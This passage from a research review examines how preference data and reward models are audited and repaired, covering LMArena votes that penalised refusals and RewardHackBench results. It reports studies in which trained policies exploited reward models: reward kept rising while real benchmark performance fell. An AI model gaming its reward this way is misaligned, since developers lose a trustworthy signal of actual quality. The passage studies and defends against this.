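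LLaMA could predict well without the payouts because earlier choices reveal much of the same information. A person who keeps returning to one machine has probably been winning there. When Xie trained LLaMA on choices alone, it still typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of 62%, compared with 25% from guessing.

The next table shows each model's accuracy and how closely changes in its predictions matched changes in the true rule's predictions. An error of 0 would be a perfect match.

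| Predictor | Typical probability given to the actual choice | Error in response to the wrong payouts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 68% | 0.54 |
| Small recurrent network | 66% | 0.50 |
| Transformer trained from scratch | 63% | 0.59 |
| Simple learning rule from psychology | 57% | 0.41 |

In the first task, the least accurate model responded most like the people it was predicting. But in a second task, where people searched a grid for high payouts, LLaMA beat the simple rule on both accuracy and similarity to people. The simple rule may also have done well in the first task because it resembles the rule that generated the data.

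The people were simulated and made long sequences of choices, whereas raters usually judge separate pairs. Xie notes that such decisions need their own tests. But the same problem can arise with ratings if length and correctness usually occur together. The score may then hardly move when an auditor changes a correct answer to a wrong one, even if the raters cared only about correctness.

### Auditing the ratings themselves

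Auditors can learn about raters by examining the ratings directly. Movva and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair. The autoencoder finds 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs where it is strong. A second model then uses the description to judge 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard features whose descriptions don't match their activity. They then estimate how each remaining feature affects the chance that raters prefer a response.

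On LMArena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect found in that dataset. The refusals were mostly appropriate, and the response voters preferred was often unsafe. HH-RLHF raters had the opposite preference, so a developer who combined the two datasets would be training on contradictory preferences.

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It picked the right response 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They then swapped the winner and loser in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% of the safety questions right, and results on other subjects didn't change significantly.

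The original model did predict the voters' choices. The repair worked because the researchers decided that those choices were a bad guide to how an assistant should behave. The same correction changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots, shifting the scores of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points.

Other findings need more interpretation. In a dataset called Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Yet 75% of the raters described themselves as politically center or left, so they probably weren't hostile to the subject. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability wasn't relevant to what users had asked. A reward model could still learn to penalize it everywhere, including in answers to questions about the environment. To fix this, developers would need comparisons in which sustainability is relevant.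 Swapping the existing labels would be a mistake, because the raters chose sensibly.

Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, studied what a policy learns from preference data. They left a language model unchanged and trained a small add-on that could only strengthen or weaken the model's sparse features. They trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences from AI judges. In a model with 2 billion parameters, the add-on lowered the training loss from 6.99 to 2.58. The loss rose to 5.12 when they switched off the add-on's changes to features for style, such as lists and punctuation, but only to 2.63 when they switched off its changes to features for concepts such as honesty and safety.

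Style therefore accounted for more than half of the improvement, and honesty and safety for about 1%. In a model with 9 billion parameters, the shares were about 21% and 6%. These results may not apply to ordinary training, because the add-on reduced the larger model's score on grade-school math from 76% to zero, while conventional training on preferences raised it to 78%. Punctuation also occurs throughout a text, so features for it have more chances to affect the loss.

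### Whether repairs last

He and colleagues used their explainer to repair reward models as well as describe them. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they identified suspicious preferences for six behaviors, including padding, formal wording, confident wording and precise statements of uncertainty. Like Bharadwaj and colleagues, they then added one of these behaviors to the losing response in existing comparisons and trained the reward models on the new pairs. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal number of ordinary comparisons.

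The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking.

| Reward model | Before | After ordinary data | After targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1.7 billion parameters | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

More than half of each improvement would have come from ordinary data. The targeted pairs added 3.1 points for FsfairX, 2.5 for RM-Mistral-7B and 0.4 for the Skywork model. They were most useful against flattery and similar tactics, where ordinary data made all three models worse. They did no better than ordinary data against stylistic tricks, which most of the six preferences involve. Accuracy on JudgeBench, which measures general ability to pick correct answers, changed by less than two points in either direction.

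He and colleagues also had to decide which preferences were faults. They regard a preference for ordered steps as a sign of quality, but think a preference for a friendly tone could lead to flattery, though some raters may simply like friendly answers.

A fixed benchmark also can't show whether a repaired model will withstand a policy trained against it. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a policy, listed the behaviors it had used to exploit the reward model, and trained a new reward model on examples of them. The new model's accuracy on test data was similar to the old one's. When they trained a policy against the new model, the policy's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark, rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. Most of the exploits were different from those in the first run.

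The paper's alternative is to look for exploits while the policy is training and subtract a penalty for each one as it appears. Nobody has to predict which exploits the policy will find, but the audit has to continue for as long as the training does.
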